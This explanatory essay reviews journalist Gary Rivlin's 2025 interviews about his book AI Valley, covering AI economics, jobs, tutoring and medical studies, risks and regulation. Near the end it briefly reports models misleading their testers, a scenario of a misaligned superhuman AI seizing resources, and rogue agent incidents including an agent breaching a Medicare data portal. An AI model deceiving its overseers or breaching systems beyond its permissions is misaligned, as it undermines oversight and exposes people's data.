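# What Gary Rivlin said about AI in his interviews and talks on AI Valley

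## What is AI Valley, and where did Rivlin talk about it?

*AI Valley* is a book by the American investigative reporter Gary Rivlin about the founders, investors and technology companies that set out to make money from generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. HarperCollins published it on 25 March 2025. Between March and October of that year, Rivlin discussed the book on radio, television, podcasts and stage. In these appearances he also said what he thought AI would do, what worried him about it and how governments should respond.

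Rivlin covered politics before he switched to technology in the mid-1990s, as the internet spread. His first book, on Harold Washington, the first Black mayor of Chicago, won the Carl Sandburg Award in 1992, according to Observatory's *Gary Rivlin*. He later worked as a reporter at the New York Times. In 2017 he shared a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. He has also won two Gerald Loeb Awards, which honour business journalism. *AI Valley* is his tenth book according to Saratoga Book Festival's *Gary Rivlin*, but Dave Davies called it his eleventh when he interviewed Rivlin for NPR's *Fresh Air*. The programme's archive keeps the transcript under the title of a book review from the same broadcast, *Karen Russell's 'The Antidote' is an American epic* (2025).

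Rivlin keeps a motto above his desk about putting complex social issues in human terms. In Digital Disruption's *Pulitzer-Winning Journalist*, he told Geoff Nielson that he would rather follow a few emblematic characters than give each issue a chapter. This approach leaves limited room for his own arguments, which is one reason to read the interviews alongside the book.

### The book

Rivlin began his reporting at the end of 2022, around the time the San Francisco startup OpenAI released ChatGPT, and finished in 2024. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. He planned to tell the story through startups and their venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies and hope that a few will grow enormously. But building the models cost so much that the story shifted towards Microsoft, Google and Meta. In TWiT's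 *Intelligent Machines 812 transcript* (2025), from a podcast he joined the day after the book was published, he acknowledged that he had finished too early to cover the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, which unsettled American investors at the start of 2025.

The book's main character is Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI. Rivlin found his way into the story through Hoffman's emailed announcement of a new company, Inflection AI. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought for $650 million in 2014. He later started Inflection with Hoffman, then left for Microsoft in 2024 with most of Inflection's staff. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and is its chief executive. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, challenged OpenAI to build a model that could ace the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American high-school students.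 In September 2022, about 30 people gathered at his house to watch a model earn the top mark.

The narrative opens with a dinner in 2015 at which Elon Musk persuaded Hoffman that AI was finally making progress, but the history behind it goes back to the 1950s. Early researchers were split between writing explicit rules for machines to follow and building neural networks, webs of simple mathematical units that adjust the strength of their connections as they process examples, so nobody has to write the rules. Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network, the perceptron, and promised more than it could do. Marvin Minsky, one of the most influential figures in the field, mocked the approach. Rivlin called the result a 50-year mistake when he spoke to TWiT, but he immediately qualified this by saying that for most of those decades computers were too weak, and digital text too scarce, for neural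 networks to have done much.

He dates the turn to the first half of the 2010s, when Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify what is in a photograph. Rivlin describes the losing entries as rule-based, which is slightly imprecise. Most of them also learned from data, but they relied on visual features that engineers had designed by hand. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design that the T in ChatGPT stands for.

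Google had its own chatbot by about 2020 but kept it from the public. Rivlin attributes this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users turned into a Holocaust denier within a day of its release in 2016. He argues that Tay scared large companies, which had revenue and reputations to protect, so a startup with less to lose went first. He bases this on conversations with people inside Google and Microsoft. His explanation is plausible, though insiders at a company that fell behind have some reason to prefer it to a less flattering one.

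Rivlin reminded several of his hosts that AI was part of daily life before ChatGPT. Spam filters, Google Translate and the pricing of online advertisements already depended on it. The change at the end of 2022 was that people could talk to it.

### The appearances

Most of the dates below come from Rivlin's own web page for *AI Valley*, which lists his broadcasts and their hosts but omits several podcasts and both stage events in the table. Audible's *A Behind-the-Curtain Peek at the AI Revolution with Gary Rivlin* (2025) dates the unSILOed episode to 28 April, but Observatory files the same interview under May. A podcast directory's entry for Digital Disruption's *Pulitzer-Winning Journalist* (2025) gives the episode's release date as 28 July. Saratoga Book Festival's *2025 Festival Sessions* (2025) lists the Saratoga Springs talk on the afternoon of Sunday 5 October.

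Three conversations are harder to date. Sandbox Labs AI's *AI Valley* (2025), an April write-up, describes an evening at the San Francisco offices of the venture firm NFX. New Books Network's *Gary Rivlin, "AI Valley"* and El Podcast's *E152* do not date their episodes.

| Date in 2025 | Programme or event | Host or partner | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Fresh Air | Dave Davies | Public radio | AI's promise, its dangers, regulation |
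| 25 March | CBS Mornings | Programme's presenters | Television | Who is cashing in on AI |
| 26 March | Intelligent Machines | Leo Laporte, with Jeff Jarvis and Mike Elgan | Podcast | History of AI, startups against giants, safety |
| 27 March | Tech Nation | Moira Gunn | Public radio | Big Tech's hold on AI |
| 17 April | KQED Forum | Scott Shafer | Public radio | How to make AI a net positive |
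| April (write-up) | NFX, San Francisco | James Currier | Stage | The AI boom and its key players |
| 27 April | Newt's World | Newt Gingrich | Podcast | Dominance of the giants, cost of models |
| 28 April | unSILOed | Greg LaBlanc | Podcast | Venture capital and Silicon Valley |
| 14 May | Eye on the World | John Batchelor | Radio | Origins and personalities of AI |
| 2 June | The 11th Hour, MSNBC | Stephanie Ruhle | Television | The job market |
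| 28 July | Digital Disruption | Geoff Nielson | Podcast | Power of Big Tech, regulation, journalism |
| 5 October | Saratoga Book Festival | Matthew Lucas | Stage | Promising and harmful uses, jobs, guardrails |
| Undated | New Books Network | Gregory McNiff | Podcast | The book |
| Undated | El Podcast | Programme's host | Podcast | Whether AI is a bubble |

Audioboom has a multi-part version of Batchelor's interview that went up on 17 August, apparently in 2026. Its description mentions Hoffman's childhood love of strategy games, his friendships from the early days of PayPal and Rosenblatt's work in the 1950s, all of which are in the book. Nothing in the description postdates 2025, so this version seems more likely to be a repeat of the earlier broadcast than a new interview. But a new interview about the same book could cover the same material, so the August segments are not reliable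 evidence of what Rivlin thought in 2026.

### How far to trust the records

The Fresh Air interview has the best text, though NPR produces its transcripts in a hurry and treats the audio as the authoritative version. When Rivlin describes the attitude of people who want AI to advance without restraint, the transcript has him saying "we can have new rules in the way". The edited highlights in Michigan Public's *'AI Valley' author worries there's 'so much power in the hands of few people'* (2025) have "no rules", which is plainly what he meant. The highlights are cleaner but much shorter, and omit, for instance, his doubts about predictions that artificial general intelligence will arrive within a few years.

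Software produced the TWiT transcript, and TWiT warns that it may not be word for word. At one point it renders "stochastic parrots", the name of a well-known paper criticizing large language models, as "sarcastic parents". More seriously, it sometimes merges speakers, as when a host's question about Hinton appears inside Rivlin's answer. A separate TWiT article, *The AI Revolution*, is labelled "AI-created, human-edited" and needs even more caution. One of its key points is that training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027, but in the interview Rivlin attributed that forecast to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and later allowed that the true figure might be lower.

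The Digital Disruption transcript is long and valuable, but it has no speaker labels and many errors. When Rivlin gives Hoffman's names for the rival camps, "Zoomers" appears twice, first for people who fear killer robots and then for people who want no regulation at all; the first must be "doomers". Anthropic's chatbot Claude appears as "clogged". "AI" is often transcribed as "I", so Rivlin's remark that AI could be a great equalizer reads as a remark about himself. The sum that venture capitalists put into AI startups in a single year appears as "100 and 3050 billion", whereas he had given TWiT a figure of $150 billion to $160 billion for 2023 and 2024 together.

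The transcript of the Saratoga Springs talk has similar errors. It gives Suleyman's name as "South women" and puts OpenAI's paper value at $500 million, though Rivlin ranks the company among the 20 most valuable in the world. He must have said or meant $500 billion.

Only limited text is available for other appearances. unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 533* has four short, time-coded passages from a 52-minute conversation. KQED's *Artificial Intelligence's Promises and Perils with Gary Rivlin* is a description that points to a video. Gingrich 360's *Newt's World Episode 835* (2025) gives little beyond the book's title, and Metacast's *Episode 835* (2025) adds a short description of what the two men discussed. In the text of Batchelor's *The Trillion Dollar A.I. Race (with Gary Rivlin)*, the host thanks his guest for "mythologizing" AI, which is almost certainly an error for the opposite.

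Like other writers on tour, Rivlin often repeated himself, which makes it easier to confirm what he said. An opinion that appears in the Fresh Air text and in two rough transcripts can safely be attributed to him, even if each rough transcript garbles a word. A statistic that appears only once, in a rough transcript, needs support from another source before anyone relies on it.

### The vocabulary and the message

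Rivlin took most of his labels from Hoffman. A doomer fears that AI will escape human control and destroy or subjugate humanity. A zoomer, or accelerationist, wants developers to move as fast as possible with few or no rules. A gloomer worries about harms AI already causes, such as bias and lost jobs, and wants strict rules. A bloomer is an optimist who wants people to develop AI carefully.

In interviews on Intelligent Machines and Digital Disruption, Rivlin called himself a bloomer, and in Saratoga Springs he said the label suited him best. When he explained the scheme on those occasions, he described only three camps and left out the gloomers, although his own concerns included bias and job losses.

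Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in every area, also came up often. Rivlin told Davies that the term has no settled definition, and he expected companies to adjust the meaning until they could announce they had built it.

Rivlin's central message changed little between March and October. He told Fresh Air that AI could do a great deal of good in medicine, science and education "as long as we're deliberate about it", but he feared that society was not.

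## What did he expect AI to do to business, jobs and daily life?

Rivlin expected AI to reach almost every part of working and private life within 10 to 15 years, and he thought a few very large companies would collect most of the profit. He had set out to find the startup that would become the next Google or Facebook, but concluded that Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, would fill those roles themselves.

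### Why he thought the giants would win

His argument starts with what a company must buy before it can offer a chatbot. Training a large model takes weeks or months of nonstop computing, and every answer the model gives costs money too. The company also needs researchers. In *How the Rise of Generative AI Rewrote the Rules for Tech Startups* (2026), an adapted excerpt from the book, Rivlin explains that startup employees used to accept modest pay in exchange for shares, but AI engineers wanted the shares plus a signing bonus and a salary that could exceed $1 million a year. Finally, the company needs data, which Google, Microsoft and Meta already had in large amounts. Rivlin told Digital Disruption that OpenAI had asked to buy access to Google's data and that Google had refused.

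In the same conversation, he said that a large venture firm might have $1 billion in a fund, while Google and Microsoft had about $100 billion in cash. But high costs alone would not shut startups out, since investors will fund an expensive business if they expect it to make money. The argument also depends on his claim on Fresh Air that chatbots were becoming a commodity. Each company's new model soon lost its lead to a rival's, most people used chatbots for free, and heavy users cost the companies far more than a $20 monthly subscription. He compared the contest to "a race of attrition", in which Google could carry such losses for five years or longer and a startup would struggle to do so.

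Inflection AI is his main example, and few startups have had a better start. It had Hoffman's contacts, Suleyman's record at DeepMind, and backers such as Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the actor Ashton Kutcher. The company raised about $1.5 billion in some 15 months, and its chatbot Pi won millions of users. Rivlin says in *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, his summary of the book, that by early 2024 the founders thought they needed another $2 billion for the next 12 months alone. After that they might have needed $4 billion or $6 billion more. Instead, most of the staff went to Microsoft, which paid Inflection's investors about $650 million to satisfy them.

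That payment is about 43% of what Inflection had raised. We can't work out the investors' losses from these two sums, because the company may not have spent everything it raised. Rivlin saw the same pattern at Character.AI, another chatbot startup. Its two founders had left Google in frustration, and Google spent billions of dollars to bring them back.

Inflection's story shows that money and contacts were not enough. It is weaker evidence that high costs made failure unavoidable, because OpenAI and Anthropic faced similar costs and kept finding investors.

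### What does a model cost?

Rivlin's figures moved a good deal from one appearance to the next.

| Appearance in 2025 | When he began, around the start of 2023 | When he finished, in 2024, or at the time of speaking | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh Air, March | Not given | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Computing for training |
| unSILOed Podcast, April | Tens of millions, maybe hundreds | Billions, if not tens of billions | Training, fine-tuning and running |
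| Digital Disruption, July | Millions to tens of millions | Hundreds of millions, if not billions | Training, fine-tuning and running |
| Saratoga Springs, October | $5 million to $20 million | $5 billion to $10 billion | Training |

His cost figures vary partly because some cover only training a model once, while others include refining it and serving it to millions of people, which costs much more. But that cannot explain why his figure for training alone was at most hundreds of millions of dollars in March and at least $5 billion in October.

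Rivlin's most dramatic number, $100 billion by 2027, which he credited to Dario Amodei, resembles one of the estimates Amodei gave in November 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Amodei guessed that the leading companies were then working at a scale of roughly $1 billion, "plus or minus a factor of three". He expected a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. By 2027, he said, companies would aim to build "hundred billion dollar clusters".

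A cluster is a large group of linked chips. Its owner can use it for years to train many models and answer customers' questions, so its price is not the cost of training one model. Rivlin confused the two when he wrote that a single model might cost $100 billion to train. Amodei's estimate for 2024 is consistent with what Rivlin told Digital Disruption but lower than what Rivlin said in Saratoga Springs. Amodei did mention training costs of $10 billion at the Council on Foreign Relations, but as a level the industry was approaching.

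The general direction of the forecast has held up better than its details. By February 2026, Amodei was explaining why Anthropic could not commit to $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027. He said that if revenue came in at $800 billion instead of $1 trillion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026). This is a larger version of the problem Rivlin raised, that a company without a tech giant's reserves has to guess its income correctly before it orders the computers.

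### Slow giants, cheap models and the sale that did not happen

Rivlin also saw disadvantages in being large. He thought fear for its reputation had made Google hold back its chatbot, and that layers of managers slow every decision at a large company. He told Digital Disruption that all of Google's public launches in 2023 and 2024 had flopped. But he thought a giant could recover from such failures. Google's chatbot Gemini still became one of the two or three most popular in the world, because so many people already reached the internet through Google.

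The Chinese startup DeepSeek had built a competitive chatbot for a fraction of what American companies paid. On Fresh Air, Rivlin said this gave hope to startups, which might not need as much money as everyone had thought. But he expected American companies to achieve the same savings and spend them on models ten times as powerful, so the cost of competing at the top would not fall. In his book summary he was more dismissive, calling DeepSeek well funded and saying it had most likely built on American advances.

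His boldest business forecast was that a giant such as Microsoft or Google would buy OpenAI or Anthropic. He told Digital Disruption this was "inevitable", though moments later he only wondered whether it was. Both companies were losing money, and he could not see where Anthropic would find $100 billion. Microsoft had already put around $15 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest funders.

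No giant had bought either company by early December 2026. In July 2025, Amodei said in Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025) that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and had already passed $4 billion. A Bloomberg programme from June 2026 is titled *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), and very few companies could buy Anthropic at anything like that price.

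Then, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes a structure that leaves public shareholders almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. A giant could not take Anthropic over by buying shares on the open market. Calling a sale "inevitable" therefore looks wrong, though the founders might still agree to one.

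His underlying worry survives in a weaker form. Startups did reach the top, but they did it with the giants' money.

### A crash, then deep change

Rivlin covered the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors poured money into almost any internet company, and the crash that followed. He expected AI to follow the same pattern. He said in El Podcast's *Are We Living in an AI Bubble?* that much of the money "is going to go up in smoke". He thought the most likely winners were the large companies that sell computing to everyone else.

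He liked to say that AI was both overhyped and underhyped. He said it was overhyped because founders who have taken hundreds of millions of dollars must promise that artificial general intelligence is close to justify the money. He explained the underhyping with an old rule of thumb that people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. He heard it from the futurist Paul Saffo in the mid-1990s, during his second interview as a technology reporter. The internet took 15 years or so to become central to daily life, and he thought AI would need 10 or 15.

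Rivlin said sensible venture capitalists put money into a bubble because they regret the companies they turned down more than the ones that failed. A failed investment costs only what the investor put in, while a missed one can cost thousands of times as much. By his account, Hoffman put $37,500 into Facebook and held a stake worth $400 million when it went public, a return of more than 10,000 to one. Hoffman's firm made 1,000 times its money on Airbnb. With one return of that size, a firm that split its money evenly among 100 startups and lost everything on the other 99 would still end up with ten times what it started with. Hoffman's firm also passed on Instagram's first funding round, which Rivlin counted as a mistake of $2 billion to $3 billion. So investors bid fast, and researchers who left Google or Meta with a memo and no product could find their new company worth billions on paper.

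He thought the tech giants reasoned in much the same way. In Saratoga Springs he said that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending $300 billion on AI and earning single-digit billions from it. But Microsoft had been late to the internet and to mobile phones, and both delays had hurt it badly, so it made sense to be in the middle of the next big change, even without knowing what it would look like.

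Spending has since gone far beyond that. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026). *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that construction had pushed Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash than they brought in. Rivlin was right that the contest would require enormous sums, but he was too confident that the giants could pay for it from savings.

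This also weakens a reassurance he gave in Saratoga Springs. Hundreds of internet companies sold shares to the public in the 1990s, but AI startups had stayed private, he said, so it would be investors who lost money when the correction came. But venture firms mostly invest other people's money, and his own book lists university endowments, charitable foundations and pension funds among their backers. The risk has also spread. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. With Anthropic's filing, ordinary shareholders may soon be exposed as well.

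The crash had not happened by early December 2026, though the Bank of England still thought share prices looked stretched on some measures, despite recent falls. Rivlin never gave a date for the correction, and his period of 10 to 15 years runs to at least 2035, so neither part of his forecast can be proved wrong yet.

He was more exact about the short term. In his book summary he wrote that AI agents would not be booking flights or handling calendars by the end of 2025. He told Digital Disruption that a personal assistant has to know its user's preferences, and that agents at the time struggled to remember anything between sessions. If he was right about 2025, it was by less than a year, since OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. Fortune reported in December 2026 (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*) that they could send email and make purchases through a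 user's accounts, and that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

### A tutor and a doctor in your pocket

When hosts asked Rivlin what good AI would do, he usually talked about education and medicine. He argued that chatbots could tutor students, since most families can't afford a private tutor but about five billion people have a smartphone. As evidence, he cited a study in Nigeria in which, he said, students made two years' progress in six weeks.

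The study is real and well designed. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank working paper, evaluated an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. The students, typically 15 years old, used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. About half of those eligible volunteered, and the researchers chose participants from the volunteers by lottery, so the students who got places are unlikely to have been keener than those who did not.

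The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions, or 18 hours in all. Students worked in pairs at a shared computer. A teacher supplied the opening prompt, then walked round the room to keep them on task. The programme's designers had written the prompt to make the chatbot coach students instead of handing them answers. On average, students attended 72% of the sessions.

Students who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who did not. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.31 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Besides English, the test covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the comparison group had less reason to have learned. For English alone, the gain was 0.23, which would move the same student to about the 59th percentile. The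 gain was 0.21 on the regular end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the programme had.

De Simone and colleagues got the two-year figure by comparing the gain with what students normally learn in a year, which put it at 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. An earlier World Bank post, *From chalkboards to chatbots*, gave only the upper end, "nearly two years". Rivlin was already using the figure in March 2025, before the full paper came out, so he probably got it from the post or from coverage of it. If 0.31 standard deviations equals 1.5 to 2 years, students normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The figure is high in large part because students usually learn so little in a year, not because they covered two years of the syllabus in six weeks.

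The design also cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the rest of the program. The lottery's winners got up to 18 extra hours of supervised English practice, and some of the gain might have come from the added time and the teachers. In its own post, the World Bank listed long-term effects and possible harms as open questions. A World Bank team verified the study's computations in December 2025, which makes arithmetic errors less likely but doesn't address these limits.

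The tutoring in Benin City also needed a computer lab, an internet connection and a trained teacher, so it was not a tutor that students could carry in their pockets. Rivlin told Digital Disruption that AI could be a great equalizer, yet the gains in Benin City were larger for students who were already doing well and for those from better-off homes. Girls, who had started behind, gained more than boys. Overall, the Nigerian results fit better with his more cautious earlier comment on Fresh Air that people overstated AI's power to close the gap between rich and poor countries.

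He made a similar case for medicine. He told Digital Disruption that only about a billion people have ready access to health care, though he gave no source. He said a doctor or nurse is better than a phone, but a parent without access to a doctor or nurse could use a phone to photograph a child's rash and find out whether to do everything possible to reach a hospital. On Fresh Air, he said he hoped that models able to read across scientific specialties would find connections no human could. He also saw promise in predictions that deaths from most cancers would fall sharply, though he did not expect AI to cure cancer any time soon.

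He also said that AI read mammograms far more accurately than doctors, but that he wanted doctors to use it to check their own work. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) have since published strong evidence for that use in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. In their randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The trial did not compare AI alone with doctors, so it does not support his claim that AI is far more accurate than they are.

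When one of his sons needed brain surgery, Rivlin talked it over with the chatbot Pi. It asked how his son was taking the news and whether Rivlin was looking after himself. He was impressed by its tone, but he told Fresh Air that it meant nothing to him, and he quoted the sociologist Sherry Turkle's remark that performing empathy is not the same as having it. He could still see the value of a chatbot for someone who was lonely or could not afford a therapist.

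### Fewer first jobs

Rivlin thought that in the short and medium term, people who used AI would replace people who did not, more than AI itself would replace people. In Saratoga Springs, he gave the example of a marketing department that shrinks from 20 people to 18 or 15. The example is less comforting than the claim, because 10% to 25% of the jobs disappear instead of going to people who use AI.

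He expected AI to affect the newest workers first, because a chatbot could not match someone with 20 years in marketing but could write a press release or a basic market report, the work companies used to give to graduates. He also said that if companies stop hiring juniors, nobody will be learning to do the senior jobs, a longer-term problem he admitted he had no answer to.

He also expected AI to eliminate a large share of customer service jobs and, eventually, most driving jobs. He told Digital Disruption in July that 8 to 10 million people in the United States drove for a living, but in Saratoga Springs in October he said four or five million. He named long-haul truckers and Uber drivers both times. Neither number is reliable enough to quote as a statistic.

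Rivlin feared that AI would destroy more jobs than it created across the whole economy, though slowly. On Fresh Air he called the effect "a slow roll" and did not expect millions of losses in a single year. He was unsure of this view because he had been wrong before. In the 1990s he reasoned that an online bookseller needs fewer staff than local bookshops do, and concluded that the internet would wipe out jobs. Three decades later American unemployment was about 4%. He also pointed out that the printing press put monks out of copying work but led to publishing and newspapers. New kinds of work are hard to imagine in advance, so forecasters who count only the jobs they can foresee tend to predict a loss.

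The evidence since then is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a gap much like the one he described. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. As the title indicates, they did not find the broad losses he feared. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly touches, which suggests another cause there, such as a weak economy.

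His expectations for customer service have more support. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, Revelio Labs (October 2026) estimated that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but a decline of that size is still closer to the slow roll he expected than to a collapse.

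## Which dangers did he take seriously, and what rules did he want?

Rivlin worried about job losses, but he told Fresh Air that maybe his biggest fear about AI was "so much power in the hands of few people". The cost of building models favoured the companies that had dominated the 2010s, and he disliked Silicon Valley's habit of putting five smart men in a room to work things out for everyone else. He had seen how badly that could go with social networks. He wanted historians, sociologists and people from other parts of the world to have a say.

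He never put the rest of his fears in order, but the same ones kept coming up.

| Danger | His example | Where he raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Power in few hands | A handful of executives decide how AI develops | Fresh Air, Digital Disruption, Saratoga Springs |
| Weapons and surveillance | None in any detail | Fresh Air, unSILOed Podcast, Digital Disruption, Saratoga Springs |
| Biased decisions | Software screens job applicants and tenants, or influences a prison sentence | Fresh Air, unSILOed Podcast, Saratoga Springs |
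| Engineered pathogens | A model that can find vaccines designs a deadly germ | Fresh Air, Digital Disruption, Saratoga Springs |
| Scams and theft | A cloned voice asks a grandparent for money | Fresh Air, Digital Disruption, Saratoga Springs |
| Paid influence | A drug company pays a chatbot to recommend its painkiller | Digital Disruption, Saratoga Springs |

Rivlin had thought hardest about bias. He considered openly racist answers a fairly easy problem. Companies can train a chatbot out of them by having people rate its answers and then adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. He worried more about prejudice that a model absorbs from its training text, which can skew a decision even if the model writes nothing offensive. He wanted people to treat AI as a tool and never put it in charge. He exaggerated when he said that AI was passing criminal sentences. Some American courts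 give judges a computed estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but the judge still decides the sentence, and many of these tools are older than generative AI.

His fear of pathogens rests on the idea that a tool for finding cures can also find poisons. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this for chemicals in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. Their software normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. When they reversed that setting, it proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of them, and making a weapon is a separate and difficult job. A living pathogen would also be harder to design than a chemical.

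Rivlin thought cloned voices could already fool a grandparent and would soon be able to fool a parent. In March 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission had warned about scam calls using cloned voices. As another illustration of AI crime, he described thieves using AI to take $1 trillion from the world's financial system before anyone noticed, a scenario he told Digital Disruption he was making up. His general worry has held up better than that example. By November 2026, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, referred to a "surge of AI-enabled cyberattacks".

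Rivlin's host, Geoff Nielson, gave the painkiller example, and Rivlin agreed with it. Rivlin did not think any chatbot was taking money for recommendations at the time. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test labelled advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not affect the answers. Rivlin feared payments that users could not see, so labelled advertisements do not confirm his fear, though they do give OpenAI an incentive to favour advertisers in the answers.

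### Is AI 60% better at changing minds?

In Saratoga Springs, Rivlin cited a study without naming it. He said it found AI about 60% more efficient at changing someone's mind, whether about a purchase or politics. The study was most likely *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in May 2025.

The researchers randomly assigned 900 people to short online debates on public issues against either another person or GPT-4. Some human and GPT-4 opponents also received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

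When GPT-4 had the personal details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. If they had been equally persuasive, it would have been 50%. Rivlin's 60% is probably a rounded memory of this number, but he presented it as how much better GPT-4 was, not how often it won. The researchers also reported that the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher (64.4 divided by 35.6 is about 1.81), with a wide range of uncertainty, from 26% to 161%.

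Without the personal details, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than people. This result fits Rivlin's number less well than his explanation that AI persuades by learning our weak points. The study did not test whether a chatbot can sell anything.

### The laser-eyed robots

Rivlin had little patience with the fear that AI will subjugate humanity, which he usually reduced to robots with laser eyes. In Saratoga Springs he said that doomers read and watched a lot of science fiction. According to Sandbox Labs AI, he said at the NFX event that models "know everything and understand nothing". In his view, they lacked the common sense of a five-year-old and were not close to acting on their own. He wanted people to worry first about harms they could already see coming.

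To support this he quoted one of the three "godfathers" of AI, almost certainly Yann LeCun, who says that AI is dumber than a cat. Rivlin added that a teenager learns to drive in 15 or 20 hours, while engineers have been trying to teach computers since the 1970s. But in the same talk he described driverless taxis carrying up to two million people a month. The other two godfathers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, disagree with LeCun. In 2023 they signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed it too, so the signatories' concern is hard to blame on films.

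Rivlin's remarks on Fresh Air support much of the doomers' case, and he disagrees with them mostly about timing. He called the models a black box and said that even their makers do not fully understand why they produce the answers they do. He was scared that systems were constantly improving in ways people do not understand, which "could be dangerous". He called this recursive learning, using the term a little loosely. The chatbots of 2025 did not rebuild themselves while people used them, and researchers who worry about recursive self-improvement mean AI that helps to build a more capable successor. He also cited tests in which a model had misled its testers. He brought up the idea of robots taking over and said it was possible, but only in the long term.

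Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known doomers, addressed the timing in a *Time* magazine essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). Rivlin's description of people who want to bomb data centres seems to come from this essay, though Yudkowsky proposed an international limit on the computing used for training, with airstrikes as a last resort against a data centre that broke it. "The AI does not love you, nor does it hate you," he wrote. He argued that even without robots or malice, a system much more capable than people would use whatever it needed, including what we need to live, if nobody had managed to align its aims with ours.

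Rivlin liked to compare AI with cars and aeroplanes, which started out dangerous and became safer as people added rules, airbags and better brakes. Yudkowsky replies that this approach works only if people survive the early failures. If the first serious failure of a superhuman system kills everyone, nobody will be left to improve the rules, so the safety work has to be done before the danger is visible.

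This is a good answer to the claim that distant risks can wait, but it assumes we won't learn enough in time from the failures of weaker systems, and nobody knows whether that is true. The choice is also less stark than either man suggests, because testing whether a model will help with pathogens is much the same kind of work as testing whether it will deceive people.

Rivlin's view of what AI could not do dates from 2025. By December 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks without help that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. Models may still lack a child's common sense, but that has turned out to be a poor predictor of what they can do.

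Agents have also misbehaved outside the laboratory. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). None of these cases amounts to an attempt to subjugate anyone. But autonomous AI arrived within about a year of Rivlin telling Digital Disruption that he did not want it "anytime soon".

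### What did Biden's order require?

Rivlin's example of a good rule was the executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. As he described it, a company with a powerful new model had to hire outsiders to red team it (try to make it misbehave) and then share the results with the government, which could not block the release. He called this light regulation.

He was right that the order required companies to share test results, but wrong that they had to hire outsiders to do the testing. Section 4.2 required them to report the results of relevant red-team tests, along with their training plans and their protections against theft, but their own staff could run the tests. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which was above outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best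 model.

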